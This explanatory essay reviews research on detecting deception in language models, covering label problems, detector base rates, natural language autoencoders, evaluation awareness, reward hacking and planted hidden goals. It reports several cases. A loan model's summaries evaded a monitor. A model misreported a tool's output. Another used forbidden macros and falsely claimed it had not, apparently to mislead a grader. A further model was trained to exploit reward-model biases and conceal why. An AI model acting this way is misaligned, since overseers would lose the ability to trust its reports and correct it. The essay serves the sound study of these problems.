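Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to detecting deception. They are concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To separate it from simpler behaviour, they adapt a scheme from research on animals:

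- *Passive deception* needs no action at all. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect cannot stop it from doing so.
- *Conditioned deception* is a reflex or a learned habit. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before.
- *Tactical deception* depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to believe. A poker player bluffs because they think the opponent will believe them and fold.

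An experiment can help distinguish the last two. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit, whereas a poker player who realised that the opponent saw through every bluff would stop bluffing.

It can be hard to tell a reflex from a strategy in a language model too. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. One copy summarised each application and another made the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training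 was so narrow, but they would want experiments to confirm it.

Role play is a second source of doubtful labels. In a scene from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK would label dishonest, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often answered "an AI safety researcher". After being told that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. The question may have raised a suspicion that Gemini did not have during the scene, but Gemini had already described its posture and voice by then, which suggests that it was treating the scene as fiction before it was asked.

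Some models announce the supposed deception. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a single letter, and added that the right answer would help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It may have been trying to refuse while still supplying a letter. Smith and colleagues also allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to leave out the explanation.

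The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was then very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, which was not the case when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. The plain statement may have persuaded Gemini. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, and anyone who assumed that Gemini still knew its real identity would wrongly label it a lie.

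All three problems arise because a label for deception depends on both beliefs and goals. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they often know neither the goals nor the beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann described a similar problem, in which many combinations of goal and planner fit the same choices. A model that only converses also takes no actions that could contradict its words.

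### Five partial solutions

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds for the missing labels. One is to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. This detector would also miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements.

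Researchers could instead use a model's written reasoning to label its responses as deceptive or honest. When a model writes out a plan to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, and a detector trained on these labels might respond only to written talk of deceiving. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most sophisticated deception they knew of still relied on written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 is skilled at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes their observation less reassuring.

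Researchers who train a model to lie, or to hold a chosen false belief, may still not know what it intends or believes. A model trained to lie may learn to give false answers automatically, without intending to deceive. A model trained on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact does not always come to believe it, particularly if the claim is implausible. Researchers have to check whether it does with the same methods they would use on any other model.

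Another option is to study models as they carry out tasks, for instance when they cheat on programming problems. In these cases, a model's actions can contradict what it says. But such cases also have more possible explanations, and current models may not engage in strategic deception in these settings at all.

A detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but nobody can show that it does without trusted examples of strategic cases. A company would want evidence that the detector works on such cases before it stopped using a model because of an alarm that nothing in the model's behaviour supported.

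Even perfect labels would not guarantee success, because deceptive acts may share no internal signal. Similarly, a chess program that chooses moves by search may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can learn to expect this manoeuvre even though no part of the program represents it, because the search finds each instance separately.

### From a signal to an intention

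The arithmetic for the French unit applies to deception too. Suppose a detector's signal is present in 90% of deceptive cases and 10% of honest ones, and 1% of cases are deceptive. Out of 10,000 cases:

| | Signal present | Signal absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 cases with the signal are deceptive, or about 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If D stands for deception and S for the signal, then

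P(D | S) = P(S | D) P(D) / [P(S | D) P(D) + P(S | not D) P(not D)]

= (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

The signal raises the probability of deception from 1% to 8%, which may justify a closer look but not an accusation. If the signal appeared in only 0.1% of honest cases, the probability would be about 90%.

Neuroscientists call inferring a mental process from brain activity "reverse inference", and Russell Poldrack warned about it in 2006. For example, researchers might see activity in a region that is active when people are afraid while someone looks at a photograph. How much this supports the conclusion that the person is afraid depends on how often the region is active when people are not afraid, and on how likely fear was to begin with.

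Serious misconduct can be far rarer than one case in a hundred. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe beyond the four it already knew about. Even a signal with one false alarm per million transcripts would have wrongly flagged about 480. A flag is more likely to be correct when an investigator is examining a single transcript that already looks suspicious. If the model's conduct already makes the probability of deception 50%, the signal in the table raises it to 90%.

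This calculation assumes the 90% and 10% figures are correct, but researchers measure both on labelled examples. If the examples labelled "deceptive" are really role play, 90% is the detection rate for role play, and nobody knows the rate for deception. The false-alarm rate also varies with the material and may be much higher on fiction than on factual answers.

A second detector helps only if its errors are independent of the first one's. If two independent detectors as good as the one in the table both fired, the probability would rise from 1% to 45%. If both respond to role play, the second adds little.

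### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need to label examples as deceptive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modules, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

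‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense. Training therefore starts with summaries of text passages, written by another Claude model that was asked to focus on what a language model would be representing internally at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, which raises this to 60–80%.

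An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the description is true, because the two modules could develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Editing a description to change the model's output gives better evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. In about half of the attempts, the new line ended with "mouse" or "house".

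The method has also led to a discovery that the researchers could check against the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it replied in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

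The descriptions also contain many false statements, and their rate stays about the same throughout training. One description, for a passage about Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred on several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure these errors only for claims about the input text. They cannot check claims about the model's thoughts in the same way. The verbaliser is itself a complete language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain.

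One case shows how such descriptions might help in judging intent. Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, which looks as if it deliberately misreported the tool's output. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how sparse-autoencoder features influence the output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result more than on the tool's.

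### Unspoken evaluation awareness

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. In one transcript, it never mentioned in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

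To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if another model judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work at Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

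Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The measure was generally higher on evaluations than on real use. When they added a direction for being tested to the model's activations, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted that direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

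The rewriting is the most useful of these checks because it changes the model's grounds for suspecting a test. The added direction came from comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with one that did not, so it might put the topic of testing into the descriptions without changing what the model believes. The two false alarms show how easily topic and belief can be confused.

The measure cannot give a probability that the model believes it is in a test, because the result depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. On the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, probably because the relevant remarks were short and the 50 sampled tokens missed them. Awareness of a test is also a belief rather than an intention, and the shutdown experiments showed that a model that suspects a test may behave better or worse, depending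 on what it thinks the test is for.

### Signals of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not want, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Reward hacking is easier to label than deception, because people can inspect the program. But the labels describe what the model did, not what it was trying to do. Cheating is also likely to happen mostly in certain situations, such as tasks that are nearly impossible or have visible tests. A classifier trained on activations from these runs could therefore learn to recognise the situation rather than the cheating.

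| Run | Signal for an intent to cheat | Signal for a type of situation |
|---|---|---|
| The model cheats on a task with visible tests | Active | Active |
| The model solves the same task honestly | Inactive | Active |
| The model plans to cheat on a task without the usual cues | Active | Inactive |

A classifier meant to detect a model's intent to cheat might respond to the cheating code itself. A signal that appears before the model has written any such code would be evidence against this, though it could still reflect an inclination to cheat rather than a decision to do so.

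Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and added the resulting difference to the activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

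This is good evidence that the model's choice depended on its internal representation of the reward. But the edited signal seems to represent a fact about the situation (even numbers earn more), which is different from an intent to exploit it. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

A training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to showing intent. The model had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and saw the line as a way to mislead it. If so, the model was acting on an expectation about what the grader would believe, which is what makes deception tactical. But training could also have taught it to add reassuring lines by habit. As in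 the test for the whining dog, researchers could tell the model that the grader ignores such lines and see whether it still adds them.

### Models with planted goals

Researchers can get around the lack of known answers by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking others to find it, as Marks and colleagues did in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of that model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The variant's goal is to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training.

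The model's training began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the reason behind the model's odd behaviour. To succeed, it had to show that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, not just list the odd habits. The agent could do this with only a natural language autoencoder and the ability to talk to the model. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions that connected the chocolate with known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because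 they revealed features for individual habits but not for what the habits had in common.

Agents could also succeed by searching the training data. They did better when they could search only the data from the first stage, which included the invented documents, than when they could search all of it. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected bad behaviour to originate there.

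A planted goal gives a clearer answer than any natural case, but it is only the goal that the trainers meant to instil. The model might instead have learned 47 separate habits. Researchers can check this by testing it on the five biases that its training text described but that it was never trained to act on. If it acts on those too, it is probably using what it learned about reward models from that text.

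Planted goals may also be unusually easy to put into words. This model had been trained on documents that named the biases, explained them and attributed them to a study. The autoencoder began as a copy of the model, so it started with some of that knowledge. A goal that arose by accident in training might have no name and no documents describing it. Even with the planted goal, success depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. When the layer was just before the middle of the network, the output mentioned reward models, and sometimes the Oxford study by name. When it was two thirds of the way through, the output often mentioned particular biases, but never the idea that connected them.
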